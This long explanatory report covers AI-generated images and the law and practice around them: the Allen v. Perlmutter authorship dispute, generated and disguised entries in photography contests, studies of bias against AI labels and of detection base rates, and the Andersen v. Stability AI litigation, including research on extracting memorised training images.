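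In January 2025 the Copyright Office published a report on works made by a person and a program together. According to the Office's summary in a later court brief, using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright protection, but using it to "stand in for" that creativity does. Copyright covers the human's own expression even when the work also contains generated material. By the time of the report, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it told the court there were thousands.

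Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book "Zarya of the Dawn" and made its pictures with Midjourney, using what Kashtanova called "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The US Copyright Office registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures and words, but decided that Kashtanova was not the author of the individual pictures. Reprinting the comic would therefore copy protected material, but taking one unedited picture from it probably would not.

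This helps the maker of a comic much more than it helps Allen, because a comic contains dozens of pictures that someone has to choose and put in order. Allen submitted a single image, and Midjourney had already generated most of its composition.

### Is prompting authorship?

Allen sued the Copyright Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, in September 2024. He argues, roughly, that an author may work through a machine, that he made creative choices and refined them over hundreds of attempts, and that the result matched what he had in mind. He also argues that any accidents along the way became his when he accepted them.

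Both sides agree that an author may use a machine. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen's lawyers compared Midjourney with a camera in August 2025, according to Law360. The comparison fails because Sarony arranged the specific things that appear in his picture. The Copyright Office notes that Allen never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of the dresses, the background or the direction of the light.

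Allen made creative choices. He told the Office that his prompts covered the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and degree of realism. The Office accepts that a prompt can be creative, and that some prompts could have copyright as writing. But copyright protects only the particular way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Thousands of different images could fit a request for a grand hall in a certain style, so the request is closer to an idea than to a particular expression.

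The Office supports this with examples from Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with upright ears and one with an ear missing. Midjourney's instructions warned that anyone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. These examples are weak evidence of what a very long and careful prompt can do, and Allen's may have been both. But he would not show it to the Office, so he has little reason to object that the Office judged him by other people's prompts.

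His 624 attempts do little to support his legal claim, though they are the most intuitive part of his case because they look like an artist's persistence. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that hard work alone earns copyright. The Copyright Office adds that needing so many attempts suggests he did not control the result, and that there is no evidence Midjourney took his first 623 prompts into account when it processed the last one.

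The Office's second point overlooks that Allen remembered his earlier prompts, even if Midjourney did not retain them. He saw what each prompt produced and adjusted the next, much as a photographer looks at a test shot and moves a lamp, so his results did not depend on chance alone. It is still unclear how far this process led him to a picture he had already imagined. He started with a woman in a space helmet and ended with figures in a Baroque hall, so the images Midjourney produced probably changed his idea along the way.

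Allen made a real decision when he chose the best picture, but that choice is only limited support for calling him the author. Choosing one picture from 2,500 gives about as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, which is far too little to determine every face, fold and shadow. Allen concedes in his own motion that picking a shell on a beach may not make anyone its owner. The Office compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, sends back several versions and accepts the last. The comparison is good because nobody would call the collector the painter, but a commissioned painter can own the copyright, whereas the Office's position leaves most of Allen's picture without an owner.

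Allen also argues that artists have long made use of accidents. In a 1951 case about engravings, an appeals court suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, he could adopt the resulting variation as his own. The Office replies that the copyist's own hand made the slip, while Midjourney generated almost everything in Allen's picture from random noise and its trained weights.

Allen has a better argument in the comparison with photography. A photographer who catches a stranger at the right moment did not create the stranger or the sky, but can register the photograph without disclaiming either. Courts protect only what the photographer contributed, such as the framing and light, and Allen might reasonably ask for the same treatment. However, viewers know that a photographer did not make the sky, while they cannot tell which parts of Allen's picture came from him, so the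 Office has a good reason to ask him which parts he made.

The Office seems to be right about this picture. Allen shaped its general idea and fixed its flaws, but he did not decide most of what a viewer sees. But ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), a website that follows AI and copyright, argues that the Office's test for authorship conflicts with the Constitution and is bad policy. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

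### The lawsuit in late 2026

In August 2025, Allen asked the judge, William J. Martinez, to rule in his favour without a trial. The Office asked for the same ruling in its own favour on 16 January 2026. The judge appears not to have ruled by early December.

Allen is unlikely to win. The judge has to interpret the Copyright Act for himself, but he can overturn the Office's factual findings only if they lack substantial evidence. He can consider only the record the Office had, which does not include the prompts. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the judge can only send the application back for fresh consideration and cannot order the Office to register the picture.

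A ruling may also matter less for newer tools. The Office told the judge that the case does not concern the models that began to appear in early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Apart from his edits afterwards, Allen could only accept a whole image or try again. Someone using a current generator can change one dress or move a lamp and keep the rest of the picture. After fifty such changes, that person may have determined much more of the picture than Allen did with 624 prompts, and on the Office's reasoning should be able to register more of it.

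## Photography prizes won by generated images, and one won by a real photograph

Jason Allen named Midjourney on his entry and competed in a category that accepted digital work. But organizers of photography contests usually assume that a camera made the picture, so an entrant can use an image generator without disclosing it. Generated pictures have won or nearly won several of these contests since 2023. In 2024 a photographer entered a real photograph as an AI picture.

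### Eldagsen's refusal

"The Electrician" looks like a 1940s family portrait, with an older woman standing behind a younger one. Boris Eldagsen, a Berlin artist who had been a photographer for about thirty years, made it with DALL-E 2 in 2022. He told Scientific American, in *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*, that he used text prompts, inpainting and outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its original frame. He entered it in three contests without saying how he had made it, and it was a finalist in all three.

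A generated image by Boris Eldagsen won a prize in the Open Competition of the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. The competition gives prizes for single images in ten categories, and one judge, Eric Schlosser, chose the 2023 winners, according to Talking Pictures' *Boris Eldagsen* (2023). Schlosser was supposed to consider composition, creativity and visual language, none of which depends on how someone made the picture. *Sony World Photography Awards 2023* (2023), Eldagsen's chronology of the affair, says the rules allowed "any device", so he sent the image in December 2022 with no explanation.

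The organisers told him on 2 March that he had won the Creative category. The next day he wrote to them about his work with AI generators, and on 7 March they replied that he could keep the award. They announced the winners a week later without mentioning AI. That day he sent their press officer a statement that his images were "synthetically produced" and not photographs, but journalists who asked about the picture got a general quotation about how photography keeps adapting. On 13 April he went on stage at the ceremony in London and refused the prize, saying that AI images and photographs should not compete with each other. The organisers had removed the picture from their website and exhibition by the following day.

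The organisers told the BBC that Eldagsen had misled them about the extent of the AI's role, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Photographer refuses top award* (2023). Seymour's *The camera never lies?* (2023) quotes them condemning a "deliberate attempt at misleading us". This is fair for the months before he won, when he kept quiet on purpose to test them, but much less fair for the month before the ceremony, when they had his written statement and did nothing with it. The dates are Eldagsen's own, and he later told Falmouth University that he had disclosed the AI's role in mid-February (*Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images*, 2023). Both versions place his disclosure before the public announcement.

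The other photographers on the Creative shortlist lost the most. The photography site Fstoppers reported that the category had no winner, so none of them benefited from his refusal.

### The headless flamingo

Miles Astray, a photographer who works under a pseudonym, photographed a flamingo in Aruba scratching its belly. The bird had tucked its neck out of sight, so it looked like a ball of pink feathers on legs. In 2024 he entered the photo, "Flamingone", in the category for AI-generated images at the 1839 Awards, whose jurors included people from Christie's, Getty Images and the New York Times. It took third place and won the public vote, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won*.

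Astray then told the organisers that his entry was a real photograph. They disqualified him and gave third place to another image. Lily Fierman, a director of the awards, called his point "important, relevant and timely" but did not want to deny artists who had followed the rules a chance to win. Startup Daily's *A photographer trolled an AI art competition with a real photo* quotes Astray calling the decision "completely justified". The other entrants lost very little, because he owned up quickly and the organisers reassigned the place.

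Astray's caption for the picture read, "Only an AI could make that up. Or did I just make that up?" In *Hasselblad Disqualifies AI image from Masters 2026 Competition, Replaces Finalist*, Đuđić takes this to mean that he did not lie outright. But anyone who enters a picture in an AI category is telling the jury that AI made it. Astray (2024) admits in *I won an AI image award with a real photo* that he felt bad about misleading the jurors.

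He also argues that the result proves nature still outdoes the machine, but one photograph chosen because it looked impossible can't prove that, and the jury placed two other pictures above it. He is more convincing when he says the jurors missed it because they did not expect a real photo in an AI category and so did not look for one. In 2023, judges of ordinary photography contests likewise did not expect generated images, but by 2026 they had had plenty of warning.

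### A finalist at the Hasselblad Masters

Hasselblad, the Swedish camera maker, runs a contest whose seven category winners each get €5,000 and camera equipment worth more than $10,000. The contest's *Rules and Terms* for 2026 disqualify anyone who uses "AI synthesis", a term the clause does not define. Entrants send JPEGs and must not remove the metadata, which records the camera and settings.

In late April Hasselblad announced 70 finalists. People on Reddit and YouTube soon noticed that one picture in the Street category, of a couple at a café table, showed an apparent Coca-Cola bottle with meaningless lettering on its label. The table was also missing some legs, according to PetaPixel's *Hasselblad Masters Photo Contest Accused of Shortlisting an AI Image* (2026). Hasselblad staff, rather than the jury of well-known photographers, had chosen the finalists from more than 108,000 images.

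Hasselblad told PetaPixel that every shortlisted entrant had to submit raw files, which hold unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, and that it would not judge the picture until it had finished checking. In May it confirmed a violation, removed the photographer and promoted the entrant in eleventh place, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026*. Hasselblad did not make a public statement or explain whether the raw file, or the lack of one, had decided the case.

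The contest went ahead, and the promoted photographer missed only part of the public voting. The other 69 finalists were affected more, because people began searching their pictures for signs of AI too. One finalist's Instagram post about his pride at being chosen was nearly lost among comments about the fake. Hasselblad could have avoided this by checking the raw files before announcing the finalists.

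### The sanitation workers of Hohhot

In July 2026 a first prize in a public photography contest in Hohhot, the capital of China's Inner Mongolia region, went to a picture of three sanitation workers laughing on a bench while one poured water from a kettle above them. Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026) reports that the writing on two of the workers' vests was gibberish. Digital Camera World's *How on earth did this obvious AI image get past the judges* notes that all three had identical faces.

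After people complained online, the city's federation of literary and art circles investigated. On 14 July it announced that AI had generated the picture. It revoked the prize, suspended the whole contest and promised to discipline those responsible. The federation admitted to lax vetting and poorly defined judging standards, and its notice cites no specific rule.

The organisers did not explain very convincingly who was to blame. A member of the federation's staff told reporters that it only reposted the results and did not judge the entries, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *官方通报：摄影一等奖作品确系AI生成* (2026). Someone at the city's photographers' association, which ran the contest for the federation, looked at the winning picture and said it really was too fake. The mistake deprived Hohhot's other photographers of a regular contest, though they had done nothing wrong.

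Generated pictures had also won prizes elsewhere in China. In a Shanghai contest, five professional judges gave first place to one, and the organisers later replaced it with the runner-up, according to an automated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Photo Wins Photography Contest, Deceives Judges in China* (2026). Sina's *AI图片频频拿摄影奖引质疑* (2026) mentions a winning picture that lost its prize because a person's face and some fruit were out of proportion.

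The public caught these pictures because they contained obvious mistakes. The best generators now rarely garble lettering, so looking for such mistakes will catch fewer fakes each year, and nobody knows how many more convincing ones have already won.

### Lying, the wrong category and the tool itself

Critics of AI in contests often treat three different wrongs as one. An entrant may deceive the organisers about how the picture was made, enter it in the wrong category, or use a tool that the critic thinks should not be allowed in any contest.

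| Entrant | Hid the method | Wrong category | Used a banned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagsen | Yes, until he had won | Arguable, since he says the rules allowed "any device" | No, by his account |
| Astray | Yes, until he had won | Yes | No |
| Hasselblad finalist | Yes | Yes, as no category accepted AI pictures | Yes |
| Hohhot winner | Apparently | Yes | The organiser cited no specific ban |

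Astray's case is useful because he committed the first two wrongs without using AI. If a real photograph deserves disqualification from an AI category, then disqualifying a generated picture from a photography category doesn't imply that generated pictures are bad, only that the entrants were competing at different things.

In September 2026, an AI-altered photo of a ram won a category called "Neon Lights" at the Maryland State Fair, and people objected to the use of AI itself. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) reports that the category allowed "embellished" pictures, but the prize caused an outcry and the fair wrote new rules on generative AI. The critics may be right that such pictures should not compete with photographs, and that is a reason to change the rules for next year, but it does not show that this entrant broke them.

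Some contests have good reason to ban generative AI even when entrants disclose it. In October 2026, Nikon took first prize in its microscope video contest away from an entry said to show cilia, the tiny hairs that clear the airways, in a child with a respiratory disease. *Nikon microscopic video competition winner disqualified for using generative AI* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Nikon found the entry broke the contest's rules on generative AI, and that its maker had used AI in post-processing. *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that scientists had spotted the signs. A scientific video is valuable because it shows how the cilia really moved, and labeling it as AI-edited can't restore that value once a program has invented some of the movement.

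Deception seems the most serious of the three, because organisers can't apply any rule to a picture whose origin they don't know. It is also the easiest to commit, and honest entrants may be at a disadvantage.

### How an "AI" label changes a score

To measure how much an AI label lowers people's ratings of a picture, psychologists have shown people the same pictures under different labels. For the first experiment in *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose 40 AI-made paintings that people in an earlier test could not reliably identify as AI. Then 65 people saw the paintings in pairs, with one labelled as human work and the other as AI-generated. The labels were swapped for some participants, so every painting appeared under both. On a scale from 1 to 7, the paintings averaged 5.29 when labelled as human work and 4.87 when labelled as AI-generated. This gap of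 0.42 is about half the gap between figurative and abstract paintings in the same experiment.

A second experiment, with 126 students, tested whether the penalty depends on how carefully people look. Some saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, and the label made a difference of only 0.11. Others had at least five seconds and were told to think about the painting's meaning, and the difference grew to 0.45. The groups differed in both time and instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. But judges in the final round of a contest have time and look for meaning, so a label would probably count against a picture most at that stage.

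In the first of six experiments in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), 119 people rated 28 images labelled at random as made by a human or by AI. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points overall, by 0.30 for skill and by 0.45 for how expensive the picture looked. More than 70% of the participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels. In the second experiment, each person saw only one of the two labels. The AI label still lowered ratings for price and skill, but its effect mostly disappeared for qualities such as colour and complexity. The bias therefore seems stronger when people compare the two kinds directly, as they do in a contest.

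De Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combines experiments of this kind. It found a small bias against AI art in people's emotional responses (27 studies) and a moderate one in their judgements of meaning and knowledge (26 studies).

Most of this research used paintings, and the participants were not contest judges. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), an experiment with portraits, is closer to photography. In it, 817 American adults rated AI-generated portraits higher for quality than professional photos of the same people. Telling them that a picture was AI-generated lowered its ratings.

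People are more likely to think an unlabelled picture was made by a human if they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human. The median score was 60%. People said their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others said so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The test can't show whether liking a picture made people think it was human-made, or the reverse. If liking a picture does have some effect, the competition judges who most admire a generated image will be the least likely to question it.

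These results mean that a dishonest entrant has two advantages, since the picture avoids the penalty and its quality makes people less suspicious. Organisers could reduce the temptation by asking every entrant to declare how they made the picture and hiding the answers from the judges until they have finished scoring. An honest declaration would then not lower an entrant's score, though organisers would still have to check for false ones.

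### What detection software would do

Software that estimates whether a picture is AI-generated looks like an easy way to check contest entries. To use round numbers, suppose a contest receives 10,000 entries, 1% of them generated, and the software catches 95% of the generated pictures but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones.

There are 100 generated entries, and the software flags 95 of them. There are 9,900 real photographs, and it flags 495. The chance that a flagged entry is generated is therefore

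$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 0.16$$

About five of every six flagged entrants took a real photograph. The software correctly classifies about 95% of both real and generated pictures, but there are 99 times as many real ones, so wrongly flagging about 5% of them produces more flags than all the generated pictures do.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on the assumptions. If 10% of the entries were generated, the software would flag 950 fakes and 450 real pictures, so about two thirds of the flags would be correct. The share would be similar if 1% of the entries were generated and the software wrongly flagged only 0.5% of real pictures. But organisers usually know neither the share of fakes nor the false-alarm rate, and at the original rates a contest the size of Hasselblad's would have to deal with more than 5,300 false flags.

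In 2023 Suzi Dougherty entered an iPhone photo of her son with two mannequins in a contest run by Charing Cross Photo, a Sydney print shop. The judges liked it but came to suspect that it was AI-generated. They wrote that they could not be sure, "but on the basis we're suspicious we can’t allow it in", according to TechRadar's *Genuine iPhone photo rejected by photography contest for looking ‘too AI-ish’*. Inside Imaging's *Sydney lab wrongfully disqualifies ‘AI image’* reports that the shop posted its suspicion on Instagram, with her picture, instead of contacting her. The shop later confirmed that the photo was real, apologised and offered her free entry to the next contest.

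A flag is useful as a reason to ask for more evidence. Asking the 590 flagged people in the example would find up to 95 fakes, and the other 495 could clear themselves if they had kept their files. A hidden watermark is a more reliable flag than software that guesses from how a picture looks. In April 2026 the lens maker Tokina withdrew its contest's top prize after Reddit users questioned the winning picture, which carried Google's SynthID watermark, according to PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026).

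### What organisers can check

The best check for a photography contest is the raw file. Image generators normally produce finished pictures without one, and forging one convincingly takes far more skill than writing a prompt. Organisers can also compare the raw file with the entry to see what the photographer added or removed. By checking only finalists, Hasselblad would have needed about 210 raw files, three each, instead of 108,000. Someone could still get a genuine raw file by photographing a good print of a generated picture, but asking for the frames taken just before and after would make this harder.

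Organisers also have to decide which differences from the raw file matter. Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) notes that many contests ban AI without separating noise reduction from generative fill, which puts new objects into a picture. Even noise reduction involves some guessing, because the software estimates the detail that the noise hid. A rule against adding or replacing anything in the scene would be easier to apply than a ban on "AI", and it would also cover collage made without AI. Such a rule suits street or news categories, but not creative ones, where photographers have long combined pictures.

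Entries in AI categories need different evidence, such as the prompts and intermediate versions. Astray had neither, so asking for them would have revealed before the vote that his flamingo image was a real photograph. Some entrants would object to such a request, and Allen probably would have, since he kept his prompts secret.

These checks burden honest entrants. Photographers must keep large files for years, particularly for contests like Hasselblad's, which sets no limit on a picture's age. They must also trust a company with their originals, so the rules should say that organisers will use the files only for checking and then delete them. Hasselblad accepts scans of film, but film photographers have no raw file and would have to send negatives instead. Most phones save only a processed picture unless the user changes the settings, so a strict demand for raw files might have excluded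 Dougherty, as the judges' suspicion did. For entrants like her, organisers could accept the original phone file and other shots from the same afternoon.

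## Andersen v. Stability AI

*Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in January 2023, was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The artists who sued complained that companies had copied their work to build the generators. Nearly four years later, no judge has decided whether the copying was lawful.

### Ten artists and four companies

In late 2022 Sarah Andersen, who draws a popular web comic, found that people could type her name into Stable Diffusion and get new pictures in her style. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, the imitations were imperfect but had the signature elements of her comics, and she wrote in the New York Times, "I see a monster forming". In January 2023 she and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site whose generator, DreamUp, ran on Stable Diffusion.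 Seven more artists joined that November, including the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, and the group added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. If the judge certifies the case as a class action, the named artists will represent everyone whose work the companies copied in the same way.

The artists' simplest claim is that training the models infringed their copyright. A company that trains a model has to download the pictures, and each download makes a copy. Copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to make copies, so the companies need either permission, which they did not have, or a defence such as fair use.

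The artists also claim that the finished model is itself a copy, because its weights contain their pictures in some altered form. This claim matters most for DeviantArt, which ran a model that others had trained and would face much less liability if only the training copies counted. If the weights are a copy, anyone who distributes them may be infringing, and so may the many people who have installed Stable Diffusion on a home computer.

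The artists also claim that Stability AI induced others to infringe copyright. In *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that infringement. The artists say Stability AI did this when it gave Stable Diffusion to other companies.

The claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, do not depend on copying. Some of the artists allege that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, published a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the program could imitate. They say customers who saw their names on it would think the artists had endorsed the product. They also claim that the recurring look of their pictures is protected as "trade dress", which usually covers the distinctive look of a product or its packaging.

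### What the judge dismissed

Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed most of the first complaint on 30 October 2023. The law firm Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* describes him as the first federal judge to rule on a challenge to such claims. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works, which American law normally requires before an owner can sue. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the complaint also alleged violations of the artists' publicity rights, unfair competition and breach of contract by DeviantArt. Orrick dismissed those claims too but let the artists rewrite most of their case. Only Andersen's claim that Stability AI had copied her registered work for training survived intact.

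Judge Orrick was especially sceptical of the claim that every picture a generator makes is an infringing derivative of its training data. He found it implausible that every output drew on copyrighted pictures in the way the artists described. Their complaint had called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool", and he told them to explain whether they meant that the program contained compressed copies or something else.

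The rewritten complaint did much better. On 12 August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims proceed against all the companies, including the claims that the model is a copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. He also allowed the inducement and Lanham Act claims. He dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment, breach of contract and removal of copyright notices from the pictures.

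At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims would be plausible if the artists' allegations were true, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win. JIPEL reports that Orrick relied partly on a boast by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, that 100,000 gigabytes of pictures had been compressed into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" every one. He also cited academic papers showing that precise prompts can reproduce training images. He noted that the model and distribution theories depend on whether the systems contain the artists' works in some form, and said he would return to the question at summary judgment, when a judge can decide claims without a trial if the important facts are undisputed.

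The case has been delayed repeatedly. After the 2024 ruling, JIPEL reported a trial date of 8 September 2026. In February 2026 Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to February 2027, and on 28 September he moved it again. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new dates. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026 and motions on 17 June 2027, and the hearing on summary judgment and class certification is on 29 September 2027. There is no trial date. The artists requested the latest delay and Stability AI opposed it. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant another.

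### A byte or two per picture

Mostaque's boast can be checked with arithmetic. The first public versions of Stable Diffusion have about 1.07 billion weights, counting the parts that read the prompt and compress the image. Stored at four bytes per weight, the file is about 4.27 gigabytes. Stored at two bytes per weight, which barely changes the pictures, it is 2.13 gigabytes. The largest part of the training data was the English portion of LAION-5B, with 2.32 billion captioned pictures. Dividing gives

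$$\frac{4.27\times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{2.32\times 10^{9}\ \text{images}} \approx 1.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.13\times 10^{9}}{2.32\times 10^{9}} \approx 0.9$$

The often-quoted figure of about two bytes per picture is therefore right for the larger file, while the two-gigabyte file that Mostaque described has less than one byte per picture. Storing the colour of a single pixel normally takes three bytes, and a Stable Diffusion picture has 262,144 pixels. The figure depends on which pictures one counts, because the later rounds of training used smaller selections. But even if the training set were only 160 million pictures, the larger file would have about 27 bytes for each, enough for nine pixels.

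So Stable Diffusion cannot contain all its training pictures, and Mostaque was wrong that it could recreate each of them. But the average space per picture does not rule out storing a few pictures well and the rest not at all. His own figures imply an average picture of about 43 kilobytes. The two-gigabyte file would have room for some 46,000 pictures of that size, or one in 50,000, if it held nothing else. A hundred would take up about 0.2 per cent of the file. Because arithmetic alone cannot exclude this, researchers have looked for memorised pictures directly.

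### The extraction experiments

The best-known attempt is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, mostly at Google. They suspected that a model would be most likely to memorise pictures that were repeated often in training, so they picked the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training data. They then used each picture's original caption to generate 500 pictures from different starting static, 175 million in all.

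If at least ten of the 500 pictures were almost identical despite the different static, the researchers took this as a sign that the model was repeating something it had stored. They then compared those pictures with the training image. To avoid false matches between pictures that shared only a plain background, they cut each picture into tiles and scored each pair by its worst-matching tile.

By this strict measure, the researchers recovered 94 training images. When they also checked the most suspicious results by eye, the total rose to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried, which were the ones in the dataset most likely to be recovered. Most of the recovered images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. About 58% were photographs whose main subject was a recognisable person, and most of the others were products for sale, logos and posters.

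The experiment gives only a minimum number of memorised pictures, because it tested only the most duplicated ones, used only their original captions and counted only near-exact copies of the whole image. It also gives the artists limited support, since a picture that appears once on an illustrator's website is much less likely to be memorised than a film poster that thousands of sites have copied. Popular artists are more exposed because people repost their work. A widely shared web comic could well appear a hundred times in the training data, but neither the paper nor any other published test shows that Stable Diffusion memorised one of Andersen's.

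Duplicates are only part of the explanation. Carlini and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model, on 500 unusual pictures that did not seem to have duplicates, and recovered three. The same method recovered none from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 unusual pictures. They also trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and generated about a million pictures, which contained copies of 1,280 training images. When they removed duplicates and retrained, the output still contained copies of 986. Small training sets are much easier to memorise, because each picture is used far more often in training and the model has more capacity to store it.

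*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli and colleagues, 2022) used a looser definition of copying and found more of it. The researchers generated pictures from 9,000 random captions in a set of 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training pictures, then compared them with those 12 million. About 1.9% were very similar to at least one training picture. The researchers counted copied parts, such as a background or an object, as well as whole pictures. Copyright can protect a substantial part of a picture, so their definition is arguably closer to what a judge would look for. But it also includes common things that nobody owns, like a standard arrangement of a sofa and a framed print.

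Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, showed that removing duplicate images from the training data only partly prevents copying. He found "template" copies, in which a model reproduces most of a picture but changes part of it, such as the pattern on a phone case. Sellers post the same product photograph with many different patterns, and software that looks for duplicates treats each version as new. Webster found such copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had removed duplicates, and in Midjourney v4.

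More recent work explains why models memorise so few pictures overall. In an experiment published in 2024, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two diffusion models on sets of face photographs with no picture in common. When the sets were small, each model reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000 faces each, the two models made almost the same new face from the same static, so neither can have been copying from its own set. Bonnaire and colleagues found in 2025 that as the dataset grows, a model needs about the same training time to make good pictures, but the time before it starts to memorise grows in proportion to the dataset. Both experiments used small pictures of faces, and real web data is much more varied and repetitive, but the results agree well with the low counts from Stable Diffusion.

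This evidence supports a narrower version of the artists' theory than the one in their first complaint. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A file that returns a particular film poster when someone types its caption seems to be a copy of that poster under this definition. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann have argued this in detail. The definition does not make the file a copy of the billions of pictures that nobody can get out of it. If Orrick reads it this way, each artist would have to show that the model memorised a work of theirs, and most probably could not. That would also make it hard to certify a class, because the answer would differ from artist to artist.

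The companies made complete copies of the pictures when they downloaded them, so the claim about training does not depend on whether the models memorised any. The case will therefore probably be decided on fair use.

### Four factors, three rulings

In a fair use case, the judge weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work or its value. No court has yet looked at the evidence and applied these factors to the training of an image generator, but three rulings on training with text show how judges approach them.

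In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train the language model Claude. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Llama. Both judges ruled in June 2025, two days apart. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross, a small company, had used the editorial summaries in Westlaw, a legal database, to train a search tool for lawyers. A trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026.

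| Factor | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (trial ruling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | For fair use |
| Amount copied | For fair use | For fair use | For fair use |
| Effect on the market | For fair use | For fair use, because the authors lacked evidence | Against |
| Result | Training was fair, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Fair use, for these thirteen authors | Not fair use |

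The first factor largely depends on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called training "transformative — spectacularly so" and compared Claude with a reader who hopes to become a writer, as The Decoder's *Anthropic won a fair use hearing* reports. Judge Vince Chhabria also found Meta's use "highly transformative". But the appeals court described Ross's use as "minimally transformative at best", because Ross wanted to answer the same questions for the same lawyers, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

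An image generator seems to fall between the two. Like Claude, it makes new material that is not in the training data. But Claude also writes code and answers tax questions, which have little to do with selling novels, whereas a generator trained on illustrations is mostly used to make pictures, some of which serve as illustrations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Andy Warhol's reworking of a photograph of the musician Prince was not transformative when his foundation licensed it to a magazine, since the photographer sold her picture for the same purpose. The artists can cite that ruling, though it concerned one image visibly derived from another.

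The *Ross* ruling is also a weaker precedent than it may look. Ross's tool was not generative, since it returned passages from existing court decisions. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and notes that Ross's advertising compared it directly with Westlaw and that some law firms switched. The ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which does not include California. Commentators split along predictable lines. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) comes from a group that represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), from a group that favours wide access to knowledge, calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

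The second fair use factor should favour the artists, because copyright protects paintings and comics more strongly than factual writing, but it rarely decides a case. Both groups of authors won on this factor in 2025 and still lost on whether training was fair use.

The companies copied whole pictures, but when judges weigh the amount copied, they also ask how much of the work reaches the public and whether the purpose required all of it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge in *Ross* counted this factor in favour of fair use because the tool showed its users none of the summaries. Both judges in the book cases accepted that a model has to learn from whole works. The extraction experiments also help the companies, because if a generator reproduces one picture in thousands even when researchers pick the most likely candidates, the public gets very little of any artist's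 work. The artists would have a stronger argument if they could show that the generators reproduce their own pictures.

The artists also lack an advantage the authors had, which was that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. Alsup would not excuse that as part of training. The company settled the claims for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports the final approval. LAION's list points mostly to pictures on the open web, many of which the artists had posted themselves. Taking them without permission may still infringe, but it is harder to call piracy.

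### Whether a flood of new pictures is harm

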